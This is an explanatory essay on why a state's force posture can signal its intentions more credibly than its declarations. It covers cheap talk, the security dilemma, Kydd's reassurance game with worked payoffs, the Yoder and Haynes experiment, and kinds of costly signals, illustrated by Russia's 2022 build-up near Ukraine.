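# Why force posture can be a more credible signal of intent than declarations

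## Why a rival discounts what a state says about its aims

In international relations, *force posture* means what forces a state has, how it equips them, where it places them and how ready they are to fight. A *declaration* is a statement of aims or policy, such as a pledge, a speech or a published doctrine. Governments use both to judge whether another state intends to attack them, but many political scientists argue that posture deserves more weight. A state with hostile plans can declare peaceful aims without giving up anything, but adopting a peaceful posture may leave it without the means to carry out those plans.

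Before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia gave its rivals clear reason to discount its statements. On 12 November 2021 the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, told reporters that "Russia doesn't threaten anyone". On 19 January 2022 the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, told CNN that Russia would not "attack, strike, invade" Ukraine. FactCheck.org's *Russian Rhetoric Ahead of Attack Against Ukraine* (2022) lists both statements among many other denials. Meanwhile, the Russian force near the border grew from about 70,000 troops in early December, by an American intelligence estimate, to about 100,000 at the start of February. On 15 February President Vladimir Putin announced a partial withdrawal. Two days later President Joe Biden said that Russia had moved more troops towards the border, according to DW's *Biden warns of 'high risk' of Russian invasion* (2022). The invasion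 began on 24 February.

### Private aims and cheap talk

Leaders know what they want and what they would fight for, but other governments have to guess. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats this private information, together with the incentive to misrepresent it, as one of the two main reasons why rational governments fight wars that leave both sides worse off than a settlement would. Even a sincere statement leaves some doubt, because leaders cannot bind their successors, or even themselves, to their current goals, as Glaser (1997) points out in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*.

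Theorists usually reduce a rival's guess about a state's aims to two possibilities. A *security-seeking state* prefers mutual restraint to exploiting a rival's restraint. An *expansionist state*, which Glaser calls "greedy", would exploit that restraint if it could. In *Fear Factor* (2024), Glaser describes the standard advice for dealing with a greedy state as deterrence, which means military strength, clear resolve and policies that weaken that state. An insecure state is harder to deal with, since the same measures may frighten it further.

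*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo 2013), a study of how leaders and intelligence agencies judge adversaries, adds an intermediate type, the opportunistic state, which wants more power but does not pursue it while the likely losses look high. Such a state could truthfully say that it has no intention of attacking this year, but its neighbours would still be unwise to relax.

An expansionist state has good reason to sound peaceful, because an alarmed rival can arm, look for allies or strike first, and any of these makes conquest harder. In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, Yoder (2026) treats reassurance as worthwhile only where the listener could otherwise protect itself in ways that harm the state offering it. In Yoder's example, Nazi Germany explained its aggression in the 1930s as the reunification of ethnic Germans, which helped to hide its wider aims. Fearon recounts that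 in July 1914 Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg also concealed how firmly Berlin backed Austria's plans against Serbia, because disclosure would have made Germany look like the aggressor to its own Social Democrats and to the British public. He even pretended to go along with British proposals for a mediation conference. The greediest states may not bother to pretend. Yoder notes that models of reassurance consistently show that a state which wants enough will press its claims at once and accept the opposition.

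Most states of either kind will therefore say that they want peace. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives what a listener can take from the statement. Let *p* be *prior trust*, the probability that the rival gives, before any signal, to the speaker being a security-seeking state. Let *a* be the chance that a security-seeking state would make the statement and *b* the chance that an expansionist state would. After hearing it, the rival's estimate is

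*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

If prior trust is 0.6 and both kinds of state always profess peace, *a* and *b* both equal 1, and the estimate is unchanged at 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.6. If one expansionist state in a hundred is too proud or careless to issue the denial, *b* falls to 0.99 and the estimate rises only to 0.602. By contrast, an act that a security-seeking state would perform four times in five and an expansionist state only once in five would raise the estimate to 0.86.

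A message is *cheap talk* if sending it carries the same negligible burden whether it is true or false. Fearon proves that under broad conditions such a message has no effect. In his model, state B announces which interests it would fight for, and state A then decides how much to take. If A took less after some announcements than after others, B would choose whichever announcement led A to take the least, whatever its real willingness to fight, and A would learn nothing from it. So in equilibrium, leaving aside cases where A picks its demand at random, A makes the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing. The model concerns threats, but the reasoning also applies to promises. If a rival became less wary after hearing a peaceful statement, expansionist states would make that statement too.

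A rival that discounts a statement keeps its earlier estimate, 0.6 in the example, whereas disbelieving the statement would lower it. Glaser criticises the idea that states should assume the worst when they cannot read a rival's motives, because their assessment should not change without new information.

Rivals discount honest statements too. On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but German leaders gave it little weight because they knew that Russia would have had reason to say the same thing as a bluff. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state, Jagow, had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

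Leaders do not always reason this way. Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on American views of the Soviet Union and British views of Nazi Germany. The evidence best fitted the view that decision makers pay attention selectively: they sometimes ignore acts that require sacrifice from the other side and trust vivid impressions that require little, such as those from a personal meeting. The Bayesian argument describes what a careful rival should conclude more reliably than it predicts what a particular president or prime minister will believe.

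### Signals, indices and force posture

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished *signals*, which are messages a state sends for others to read, from *indices*, which are facts or conduct that observers believe because they seem hard to fake. Snyder (2000), in *Robert Jervis*, describes indices as too costly, or too integral to the actor's make-up, to counterfeit, and says that scholars now commonly call signals "cheap talk" and indices "costly signals".

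A *costly signal* now means an act that gives evidence of a state's aims because a state with other aims would find it too burdensome to copy. It is closer to what Jervis called an index than to what he called a signal.

The details of the Russian build-up suggest that force posture falls mostly among the indices. The Economist's *Ukraine and Russia* put the force at around 100 battalion tactical groups, each with about 1,000 troops and its own air defence, artillery and logistics, and described units leaving large bases for staging areas near the border. Janes (2022), a defence intelligence publisher, tracked ground forces from Russia's Eastern Military District into Belarus. S-400 air defence systems also arrived there, including one battalion probably from Khabarovsk, near the Pacific. Satellite images of 21 February in RFE/RL's *Satellite Photos Show Bolstering Of Russian Forces And Supplies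 Around Ukraine* showed a new field hospital at a garrison outside Belgorod and fresh troops less than 20 kilometres from Ukraine. All of these deployments would be useful in a war, and they take money and effort whether or not anybody is watching.

Three American officials told Reuters, in a January report that VOA carried, that Russia had moved blood supplies to its formations near Ukraine. Ben Hodges, a retired American lieutenant general, said this did not guarantee an attack but that no army would launch one without it. The absence of blood would therefore have been strong evidence against an imminent invasion, but how much its presence raised the odds of one depended on whether a bluffing government would also have moved it.

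Observers also have to establish the facts before they can interpret them. The American officials spoke anonymously, and Ukraine's deputy defence minister, Hanna Malyar, denied the report and said it was meant to spread panic, according to Overt Defense's *Ukraine no evidence of Russian medical stockpiling so far* (2022).

A government that knows satellites are overhead can arrange its forces to mislead observers, a kind of manipulation that Jervis's book examined at length. How an observer reads an index also depends on their theory of what it indicates. In Yarhi-Milo's example of domestic unrest, an official will read riots in a rival's cities as a warning only if the official believes that shaky governments start wars to distract their publics. Tanks near a border are also ambiguous, because a state may put them there out of fear or greed.

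### The security dilemma

John Herz named this difficulty the *security dilemma* in 1950, and Jervis wrote its best-known treatment in 1978. It exists when the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. If one state arms out of fear, its neighbour sees the weapons but can't see the motive, so it arms too. Two states that are both seeking security can end up in an arms race or a war.

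Reassuring words do little to stop a security dilemma. Foreign Policy's *Does Anyone Still Understand the 'Security Dilemma'?* discusses a NATO video that presented the alliance as purely defensive and without designs on Russia. The article argues that Moscow would be unlikely to take this assurance at face value, even though it might be correct.

Posture can also mislead, usually by causing too much alarm. Glaser lists several reasons why a state that wants only security might still buy offensive weapons. Attack may have a great advantage over defence, or the state may have promised to protect allies. It may expect to have to retake ground lost at the start of a war, or hope to deter an attack by threatening a counterattack. In Snyder's account of Jervis, the security dilemma eases when defence is easier or cheaper than attack. It eases most when outsiders can readily tell offensive weapons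 and strategies from defensive ones, because a state can then protect itself without giving its neighbour much to fear.

### Showing resolve and giving reassurance

A state may want to convince a rival of its *resolve*, meaning its willingness to accept losses, and even go to war, to get or keep something. It may instead want to provide *reassurance* that it does not intend to attack or coerce the rival. Yoder distinguishes the two situations by the kind of lie each encourages. In a dispute over territory, a state gains by exaggerating how much it wants the territory, so states that care little about it also act determined. A state that hopes to avoid opposition gains by understating what it wants, so hostile states pretend to be harmless.

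Massing a hundred thousand troops on a border is fair evidence of a state's resolve, but it can undermine the state's claims of goodwill. In January 2022, outsiders could read the Russian build-up as preparation for war or as a way to extract concessions from the West. After talks in Geneva, Ryabkov rejected both readings, saying that Russia had no intention of invading and so had "nothing to trade with".

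Coercion often needs both a threat and a promise. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that the threat "stop or I'll shoot" implies a promise not to shoot a person who stops. A target who doubts the promise has no reason to obey.

Yoder argues that reassuring a rival is generally harder than demonstrating resolve. Building weapons to prove its determination leaves a state better armed for the fight it is prepared to have, whereas a peaceful state that cuts its forces to prove its good intentions becomes more vulnerable to the rival or to a third country, and so may decide against the cuts. If peaceful states then send only weak signals, hostile states can easily imitate them. Some theorists hold that reassurance is effectively impossible, but Yoder does not go that far. Much depends on the kind of cost an act carries, and scholars distinguish four kinds by when the state incurs the cost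 and whether it can avoid or recover it.

### When a declaration carries a cost

Some declarations are more than cheap talk. Fearon lists five common ways to make an announcement costly. Four are material or diplomatic: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliance treaties and supporting troops in a foreign land. The fifth is to create a domestic political penalty for the leader if the announcement proves false. A leader who publicly vows to defend a province and then abandons it looks weak or incompetent to the people who can remove him. Political scientists call this penalty *audience costs*. A leader who means the vow never incurs the penalty, so making the vow is risky only for a bluffer. Fearon adds that reputation can have a similar effect when states expect to meet again in similar enough circumstances.

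Even a private statement can be informative if the listener's reaction might hurt the speaker. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) models negotiations in which a threat may cause a breach in relations well beyond the issue at hand. A less resolved state then has reason not to threaten, so the listener learns something from a threat even though making it takes no resources. Yoder describes how a state can also become more credible on one issue by conceding that it cares less about another. In the 1960s, the United States acknowledged that it was willing to back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its commitment to stand firm over Berlin more credible.

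These mechanisms work better for threats than for promises of restraint. A public that values toughness will punish a leader who backs down, but it has little reason to punish one who breaks a promise to go easy on an adversary. Yoder reports that some experiments have found weaker audience costs for assurances than for threats, and others have found none. Experiments by Levy and colleagues in 2015 and by Quek in 2017 suggested that audience costs could make assurances believable, but Takei and Paolino failed to replicate either result in 2023. The original experiments also simulated acute crises, which differ from the long effort to convince a rival of one's general aims.

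Allies might instead punish a state that breaks its promise. This works only if the state has allies whose displeasure matters and who could credibly leave, and if those allies object to the breach. Allies who share the same rival may well not object. Andrew Kydd, a political scientist who models trust between states, has suggested that a leader could publicly embrace a pacifist ideology so that voters would resist any later aggression. Yoder answers that the same voters would also resist a hard line against third countries, which a peaceful state with dangerous neighbours may need to take.

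## How a costly act separates peaceful states from aggressive ones

The earlier calculation, in which a rival's estimate rose from 0.6 to 0.86, depended on the assumption that security-seeking states perform an act more often than expansionist ones. A theory of reassurance has to explain why expansionist states would not copy the act.

The best-known answer is a game-theoretic model by Andrew Kydd. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), Kydd finds that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. He used the model to discuss Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's gestures, and returned to it in a 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2020), Yoder and Haynes gave the model simple payoffs to test it on students playing for money, which also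 makes the argument easy to check by hand.

### Two states and two rounds

Two states choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, so neither can wait for the other to go first. Cooperating might mean pulling troops back from a border, and defecting might mean leaving them there. Each state then sees what the other did, and both choose a second time.

The second round has the payoffs below, and the first round has the same payoffs multiplied by α. If α is 0.2, the first round matters a fifth as much as the second, as when a state withdraws a few regiments before deciding whether to sign a treaty covering all its forces in a region. If α is 2, the first round matters twice as much as the second.

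| Outcome in the second round | Payoff to a security-seeking state | Payoff to an expansionist state |
|---|---|---|
| Both states cooperate | 1 | 2/3 |
| It defects and the other cooperates | 2/3 | 1 |
| Both states defect | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| It cooperates and the other defects | 0 | 0 |

The two kinds of state differ only in the first two rows, and do equally badly when a rival exploits them. Game theorists call the security-seeking state's preferences a *stag hunt* and the expansionist state's a *prisoner's dilemma*.

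Each state knows its own kind but not the other's. Prior trust, called *p* in the earlier formula, is *t* here. For simplicity, the two states trust each other equally. Kydd shows that the main results hold without this assumption.

First suppose there is only one round. An expansionist state always defects, because defecting brings it 1/3 more than cooperating whatever the other state does. A security-seeking state does 1/3 better by cooperating than by defecting if the other state cooperates, and 1/3 worse if it defects, so it cooperates only if it thinks the other state is at least 50% likely to cooperate. When *t* is below 1/2, that probability is too low even if every security-seeking state would cooperate. The result is the security dilemma in its simplest form, in which two security-seeking states defect and receive 1/3 each, although both would have preferred to cooperate and receive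 1.

### When the first move reveals a state's aims

A first round lets states learn about each other before the main decision. Suppose security-seeking states cooperate in it and expansionist states defect. Each side then knows the other's aims. In the second round, two security-seeking states cooperate, and every other pair defects. Theorists call this *separating*, because states with different aims act differently in the first round. When both kinds act alike, they are *pooling*, and the rival learns nothing.

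Separation is stable only if neither kind of state would do better by acting like the other. This depends on whether each kind gains more in the second round from having cooperated than it gives up in the first.

Both kinds of state gain the same amount from being believed. With probability *t*, the partner is security-seeking and will cooperate in the second round after seeing cooperation in the first. Either kind of state then gets 1 instead of 1/3, the security-seeking state through mutual cooperation and the expansionist state by exploiting the partner it has fooled. The expected gain is therefore 2*t*/3.

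The sacrifice differs. An expansionist state that cooperates in the first round always gives up α/3. It takes 2α/3 from a cooperative partner when it could have taken α, or gets nothing from a defecting partner when it could have had α/3. It will decline to imitate a security-seeking state if this sacrifice is at least as large as the expected gain:

α/3 ≥ 2*t*/3, or α ≥ 2*t*

A security-seeking state runs a risk but does not make a certain sacrifice. By cooperating it gains α/3 if the partner is also security-seeking, and loses α/3 if the partner is expansionist. Its expected loss is (1 − *t*)α/3 − *t*α/3, which comes to (1 − 2*t*)α/3. It will go ahead if this is no larger than the expected gain:

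(1 − 2*t*)α/3 ≤ 2*t*/3, or α ≤ 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*) when *t* is below 1/2

When *t* is 1/2 or more, a security-seeking state expects to lose nothing by cooperating, so there is no upper limit.

With prior trust of 1/3, a gesture separates the two kinds of state if α lies between 2/3 and 2. When α = 1, the two rounds matter equally. Over both rounds, a security-seeking state can then expect 8/9 if it cooperates at the start and 7/9 if it defects. An expansionist state can expect 8/9 if it defects at the start and 7/9 if it cooperates to appear peaceful. Each does better by acting according to its real aims, so a state can raise its trust in a rival from 1/3 to 1 if the rival cooperates and lower it to 0 if the rival defects.

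The gesture in this model is a gamble that need not destroy any resources. A security-seeking state that trusts its rival enough expects to benefit from it immediately. Yoder argues more generally that a credible signal must leave a dishonest sender worse off, but not necessarily an honest one. Here, the expansionist state is deterred mainly because making the gesture would mean giving up the chance to exploit a cooperative rival now.

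### Gestures that are too small or too large

If α falls below 2*t*, an expansionist state may find it worthwhile to imitate a peaceful one. The outcome then depends on how much the states initially trusted each other.

With prior trust of at least 1/2, both security-seeking and expansionist states cooperate in the first round. Suppose *t* is 2/3 and α is 0.6. The expansionist state gives up 0.2 in the first round in return for an expected 0.44 in the second, so it cooperates. Because both kinds act alike, observers learn nothing from the first round and their estimate stays at 2/3. That is high enough for security-seeking states to cooperate in the second round, where one partner in three will exploit them. Yoder and Haynes call this cooperative pooling. An observer who looked only at the first round could easily mistake its perfect cooperation for proof of good intentions.

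When prior trust is below 1/2, expansionist states would not benefit if they all imitated. If *t* is 1/3 and every expansionist state cooperated at first, the estimate would stay at 1/3, security-seeking states would defect in the second round, and the imitators would gain nothing from their sacrifice. If no expansionist state cooperated, security-seeking states would believe the gesture, and expansionist states would benefit from imitating it. The result is a mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which expansionist states imitate some of the time and security-seeking states respond to cooperation by cooperating some of the time. To keep the estimate after a cooperative gesture at 1/2 or above, no more than half of the expansionist states can be imitating. A small gesture from a distrusted state is therefore weak evidence, but it does raise the estimate.

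A gesture can also be too large. When *t* is below 1/2 and α exceeds 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*), a security-seeking state stands to lose too much if its partner turns out to be expansionist. It defects, as expansionist states do, and both kinds defect again in the second round, an outcome called competitive pooling. Hardly any state would make so large a gesture, though it would be very persuasive because an expansionist state would be even less willing to make it than a security-seeking one.

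The two formulas reproduce the table of predictions in Yoder and Haynes, which covers eighteen combinations of trust and stakes. At *t* = 1/3, the table lists mixed behaviour for α of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, separating for 0.8 and 1, and competitive pooling for 2. Because α = 2 is exactly the upper limit for separating, a security-seeking state can expect 11/9 whichever move it makes, and either classification fits the payoffs. At *t* = 1/2, separating begins at α = 1. At *t* = 2/3, it requires α of at least 4/3, so it appears in the table only at 2.

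The model also has an equilibrium, at every level of trust and stakes, in which both kinds of state defect in both rounds. If everyone expects defection, nobody gains by cooperating alone. Kydd sets this outcome aside because states that trust each other enough could coordinate on something better. That is reasonable for two governments with some shared understanding of what a first gesture means. But the model still shows only that reassurance can succeed between rational states, not that it must.

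### Why the margin shrinks as distrust grows

The model bears on a long-running debate in international relations. *Offensive realists* hold that states cannot learn one another's intentions with any confidence and have to prepare for the worst. They do not deny that a sufficiently dramatic concession would be informative, but they argue that no gesture is both safe enough for a frightened state to make and risky enough that a hostile state would refuse to copy it. Yoder and Haynes call this a "Goldilocks problem". Evan Montgomery, for instance, has stressed how vulnerable persuasive gestures leave the state that makes them.

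Kydd replies that a suitable gesture always exists between security-seeking states, "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". This holds for the payoffs used here. As long as *t* is above zero, 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*) is larger than 2*t*, so there is always a range of gestures that are neither too small nor too large. The width of that range depends heavily on trust.

| Prior trust | Smallest α that separates | Largest α that separates | Largest divided by smallest |
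|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0204 | 1.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 2 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 1 | no limit | no limit |
| 2/3 | 1.33 | no limit | no limit |

At a prior trust of 1/3, the largest workable gesture is three times the smallest. At 0.1 it is only a quarter larger, and at 0.01 the two are within about 2% of each other. The range narrows because the two kinds of state differ only in how they feel about a partner who cooperates. A state that is almost sure its partner is hostile expects the partner to defect, and cooperating with a defector hurts security-seeking and expansionist states equally. So under deep distrust, the gesture is nearly as unattractive to a security-seeking state as to an expansionist one.

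A small mistake about trust can then make a gesture fail. Suppose a state believes prior trust is 0.1 and chooses α = 0.22, well inside the workable range. If trust is actually 0.12, the gesture had to be at least 0.24, so an expansionist state would find 0.22 worth copying. If trust is actually 0.08, 0.22 is too risky for a security-seeking state, which should risk at most about 0.19. Governments don't know these probabilities this precisely, and they don't know how much a rival values a few regiments relative to a treaty.

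The lower limit rises with trust because an expansionist state that already enjoys some trust is more likely to find a partner it can deceive in the second round. It will therefore accept a larger sacrifice in the first round, and only a larger gesture will expose it. Between states that already trust each other, a modest concession may keep relations pleasant without revealing much about either state's aims.

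Kydd's result also requires that a state can adjust the size of its concession as finely as necessary. Suppose instead that the only concession available matters as much as the later decision, so that α is fixed at 1. The concession then separates security-seeking states from expansionist ones only if prior trust is between 1/4 and 1/2. Below 1/4, security-seeking states will not risk it, and above 1/2, expansionist states will copy it. Some military concessions, such as withdrawing battalions, are easy to scale up or down, but others, such as closing a country's only forward naval base, are hard to scale.

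There is a practical case for starting with a small gesture, but in the two-state game it must still be large enough that an expansionist state would miss what it gave up. Kydd's *Overcoming Mistrust* (2000) shows how small initial gestures can also build enough trust for groups to cooperate in a social dilemma. It extends the result to actors who are not altruistic but deal with one another repeatedly.

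The calculation also holds the balance of power fixed between the rounds. An expansionist state that expects to be much stronger later has more reason to behave well now, which makes its restraint less informative.

### Testing the model with students

Yoder and Haynes ran the game in an experimental economics laboratory at Purdue University. They gathered 8,046 observations from 321 people, almost all undergraduates, over eighteen sessions. Participants played 24 to 43 games in each session. Before every game, the researchers paired the players at random and gave each one either the security-seeking or the expansionist payoffs. Players knew their own payoffs but only the odds of facing each kind of partner. Those odds set prior trust at 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3, and α took one of six values from 0.2 to 2.

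After the first round, each player saw the partner's move and guessed the partner's type, earning 50 cents for a correct guess. Players also rated their confidence in the guess from 50% to 100%. In the second round, a security-seeking player earned a dollar for mutual cooperation and nothing if exploited. Yoder and Haynes recorded beliefs as well as choices so they could check whether a gesture had changed what players believed about their partners.

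Yoder and Haynes deliberately chose conditions that favoured the model, reasoning that a theory that fails even under ideal conditions is unlikely to explain much outside the laboratory. In 14 of the 18 combinations, the model predicts that every pair of security-seeking players will cooperate in the second round.

As the model predicts, a cooperative signal was stronger evidence that a player was security-seeking when the stakes were higher. Security-seeking players sent fewer than 60% of the cooperative signals at the lowest stakes (α = 0.2) and nearly 85% at the highest (α = 2). If about half of the players were security-seeking, as equal use of the three trust levels would imply, a cooperative signal should have multiplied the odds that its sender was security-seeking by less than 1.5 at the lowest stakes and by close to 6 at the highest.

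This happened because expansionist players stopped cooperating at lower stakes than security-seeking players did. Their first-round cooperation rate fell sharply as α rose from 0.2 to 0.4. Security-seeking players cooperated at a roughly constant rate until α reached 0.6, then became much more cautious. A partner's cooperation also raised players' trust more when the stakes had been higher. After mutual cooperation at high stakes, security-seeking players were more likely to cooperate again.

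Pairs of security-seeking players were markedly less likely to cooperate in the second round when α was 0.2 or 2 than at the four values in between. Small gestures were common but unconvincing, while few players made the large gestures that did convince. The same pattern appeared even when prior trust was high, where the model predicts that every security-seeking pair will cooperate regardless of the stakes.

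But overall cooperation was far lower than the model predicts. Across all levels of trust, the success rate for security-seeking pairs peaked at just over 40%, when α was 0.6. With prior trust of 2/3, it peaked at 54%, when α was 1. With prior trust of 1/3, between 60 and 80% of security-seeking pairs failed to cooperate in the second round even at medium stakes, with α between 0.4 and 1. The model predicts no failures among these pairs when α is 0.8 or 1.

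Part of that gap arises because a pair fails if either player defects. If two players each cooperate 63% of the time, independently of one another, both will cooperate only about 40% of the time. So 60% of pairs can fail even when most individuals are willing to cooperate.

Hesitation also makes it rational for others to hesitate. If prior trust is again 1/3 and four in ten security-seeking players defect in the first round out of caution, the chance of meeting a cooperative partner falls from 1/3 to 1/5. Replacing *t* with 1/5 in the two formulas lowers the workable range of α from 0.67–2 to 0.4–0.67. Gestures that should have been safe are now too risky, and only smaller ones work. This would fit Yoder and Haynes's preliminary trials at low trust, where success peaked at lower stakes than the model predicts.

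Even so, many players were more cautious than other people's behaviour justified. Yoder and Haynes recalculated the best strategy using the cooperation rates they observed. Security-seeking players defected in the first round 43.4% of the time in conditions where they should still have cooperated. For example, with prior trust of 2/3 and α of 0.6, cooperating in the first round had an expected payoff of 91 cents, compared with 65 cents for defecting.

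Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that aversion to risk may account for part of this, since a player who dislikes gambling might accept a lower average return. But the players' stated beliefs suggest that some people also expect the worst and discount good evidence against it. Where cooperation was the better choice, security-seeking players who nevertheless defected raised their trust by an average of 19 percentage points after seeing their partner cooperate, compared with 25 points for those who had cooperated themselves. The defectors also guessed their partner's type correctly less often, 65% of the time compared with 79% for the cooperators.

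On this reading, offensive realists are wrong about what rational states must do but may describe how some decision makers behave. Yoder and Haynes attribute worst-case thinking more to individuals and their circumstances than to the international system. The same gesture could therefore reassure one government but not its successor.

The experiment also gives reason to doubt Kydd's more optimistic claim about prior trust. When trust was low, security-seeking players were less likely to make a cooperative gesture, and pairs of them were less likely to end up cooperating. This is consistent with the algebra, which implies a narrower range at lower trust. But it suggests that people struggle to find or use that range well before it becomes as narrow as it is at a trust level of 0.1, which the experiment did not test.

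### What student players can and cannot show

Using undergraduates is an obvious weakness in a study meant to tell us about governments. Yoder and Haynes argue that it casts more doubt on the size of the effects than on their direction. Their participants, whom they describe as majors in a highly ranked economics programme, could probably follow the incentives. If foreign policy officials reason more carefully than students, they should respond to the costs of a gesture at least as consistently. They might also come closer to the model's high rates of cooperation, so the failure rate of 60 to 80% should not be read as a forecast for real rivals.

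It is also unclear whether officials reason this way. A 2006 study by Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz found that students and military officers differed in their choices, in how much information they gathered and in how they responded to uncertainty. Yoder and Haynes reply that the study used realistic scenarios, which leave more room for professional background to matter than an abstract game does. Their reply supports using an abstract game to test the model, but real decisions are more like the scenarios. Yarhi-Milo's archival evidence that leaders attend selectively to costly acts is another reason not to assume that experience makes people better at Bayesian updating.

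The large number of observations should not inspire too much confidence either, because each participant contributed about 25, and one person's choices are not independent evidence about how people in general behave. Repeated play did allow a check on whether participants had misunderstood the game at first or lost interest later. Yoder and Haynes found no meaningful change in behaviour over a session.

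The experiment would have a more basic limit even if the participants had been generals. The researchers told the players the exact odds of facing an expansionist partner, fixed the value of every outcome and reported each move accurately. The experiment could therefore show how people respond to a gesture when they know what the other side gives up by making it, but not whether withdrawing a tank division really hurts an expansionist government more than a security-seeking one, or whether a rival would notice the withdrawal and correctly judge how much the government had given up.

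## What sunk investments reveal, and what they do not

In Kydd's game, an expansionist state that makes a peaceful gesture gives up a chance to exploit its rival. Many military gestures involve a simpler sacrifice, which is money the government cannot get back. Such spending is good evidence that a state badly wants something, but much weaker evidence that it means no harm, because a state planning an attack may also badly want its rival's trust.

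### Sinking costs and tying hands

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They *sink costs* when they take a step that is expensive from the start, such as mobilising troops. They *tie their hands* when they arrange to suffer later only if they fail to carry out a threat or commitment. The usual example is a leader who vows to defend a province and then risks audience costs by backing down.

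The idea of a sunk-cost signal came from economics. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, education doesn't make workers more productive, but employers can still infer ability from it because more able workers find it easier. Similarly, a pure sunk cost in a crisis only shows that the state cares enough to incur it, since it doesn't make fighting more attractive relative to backing down.

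In Fearon's model, a defender chooses how large a signal to send, a challenger decides whether to press its claim, and the defender then fights or gives way. In equilibrium, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. On average they do better by tying their hands, because a sunk cost hurts the defender even if the challenger stays away, whereas a threat backed by audience costs does the defender no harm if it works. However, tying hands creates a greater risk of war, because leaders will then fight in some cases where they would otherwise have given way.

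Yoder explains that half-measures fail in this model because a determined leader loses nothing by tying hands. Such a leader would make the firmest commitment available, so a challenger can take anything less as a sign of weakness. Fearon concedes that this reasoning does not seem to hold in every real crisis and leaves the discrepancy unexplained.

### Four kinds of cost

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that sunk costs and tied hands differ both in when a state pays and in whether payment depends on what it does later. A state pays a *sunk cost* immediately, regardless of what it does later. It pays a *tied-hands cost* in the future, and only if it breaks its word. Varying the two features separately gives two more types. A state pays an *installment cost* in the future regardless of what it does. It pays a *reducible cost* immediately but recovers it if it keeps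 its word.

The table shows what a state ends up paying for a signal of size 10 that backs a threat to fight, assuming it can recover a reducible cost in full.

| Kind of cost | The rival does not challenge | The rival challenges and the state fights | The rival challenges and the state backs down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Tied-hands | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Installment | 10, paid later | 10, paid later | 10, paid later |
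| Reducible | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Sunk and installment costs are the same whether the state fights or backs down, so they don't affect that decision. Tied-hands and reducible costs make backing down worse by 10 relative to fighting, so they can change what a state will do as well as reveal what it wants.

Few real signals are purely sunk costs or purely tied hands. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) suggests military exercises held far from the potential war zone as an example of a sunk cost. Fearon cited President Bill Clinton's mobilisation before the American intervention in Haiti as an example of tied hands. The mobilisation was so large and public that calling it off would have been a serious embarrassment.

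Running a nuclear base in an ally's country is mainly an installment cost. Quek puts the total cost of building nuclear storage at existing European airbases at $384 million, and the upkeep of a single base at about $260 million a year. The annual figure is crude, since it spreads the projected cost of the American arsenal evenly over 3,800 warheads and assumes that 20 of them are at the base. Even so, cumulative upkeep probably exceeds the construction cost within a few years. A rival may discount these future payments, because a government can often close a base and stop paying. The rival has less reason to discount them if dismantling the base would cost more than keeping it.

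Preparing a population for war is a reducible cost. Bomb shelters make a war less painful for the state that built them, even though they do little to win battles. Quek describes two other ways a state can recover what it spent. A state that buys weapons now will not have to buy them during the war, and a government that loses popularity by raising taxes for defence may look far-sighted if war comes.

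During the Cuban missile crisis, President John F. Kennedy announced on 22 October 1962 that he had evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo. Soviet military intelligence later reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. The report reached Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, just before he decided to write his letter of 26 October proposing a settlement. He had also learned that American forces were on heightened alert and that, according to a journalist's leak, Washington was close to intervening in Cuba, so it is hard to say how much the hospital report influenced him. Like the hospital preparations, the blood supplies that Russia reportedly sent to the Ukrainian border in 2022 would be a reducible cost.

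### Mobilisation also changes the odds of winning

Fearon used mobilisation as an example of a sunk cost, but governments mobilise mainly to be ready to fight. Slantchev built a model in which mobilising is expensive whatever happens next and also raises the chance of victory.

Suppose a territory is worth 80 to a state, and a war would cost it 30 on top of what it spends on its forces. In Slantchev's model, if neither side gains from striking first, the state's chance of victory is its share of both sides' mobilised forces. With 5 units against the rival's 20, it has a one in five chance of winning. Fighting is then worth 80 × 0.2 − 30, or −14, so it would rather back down. With 20 units against 20, its chance is one in two and fighting is worth 80 × 0.5 − 30, or 10, so it would rather fight. The money it spent on troops is gone either way, and it wants the territory as much as it did before.

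An observer who sees a mobilisation has two reasons to expect a fight. States that want the territory more are more likely to mobilise, and any state that has mobilised has more to gain from fighting. Slantchev finds that bluffing becomes possible under these conditions, contrary to Fearon's result. Each side can also arm enough to make itself willing to fight but not enough to make the other give way, so both come to prefer war to capitulation.

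Historical evidence suggests that mobilisation works more through its military effect than its expense. In *Hand-Tying through Military Signals in Crisis Bargaining*, Post and Sechser used new data on coercive threats in international crises and found that mobilisation made threats more effective when a state demanded that its target change course. The likely reason was that mobilisation shifted the local balance of forces, not that it put the leader's reputation at stake.

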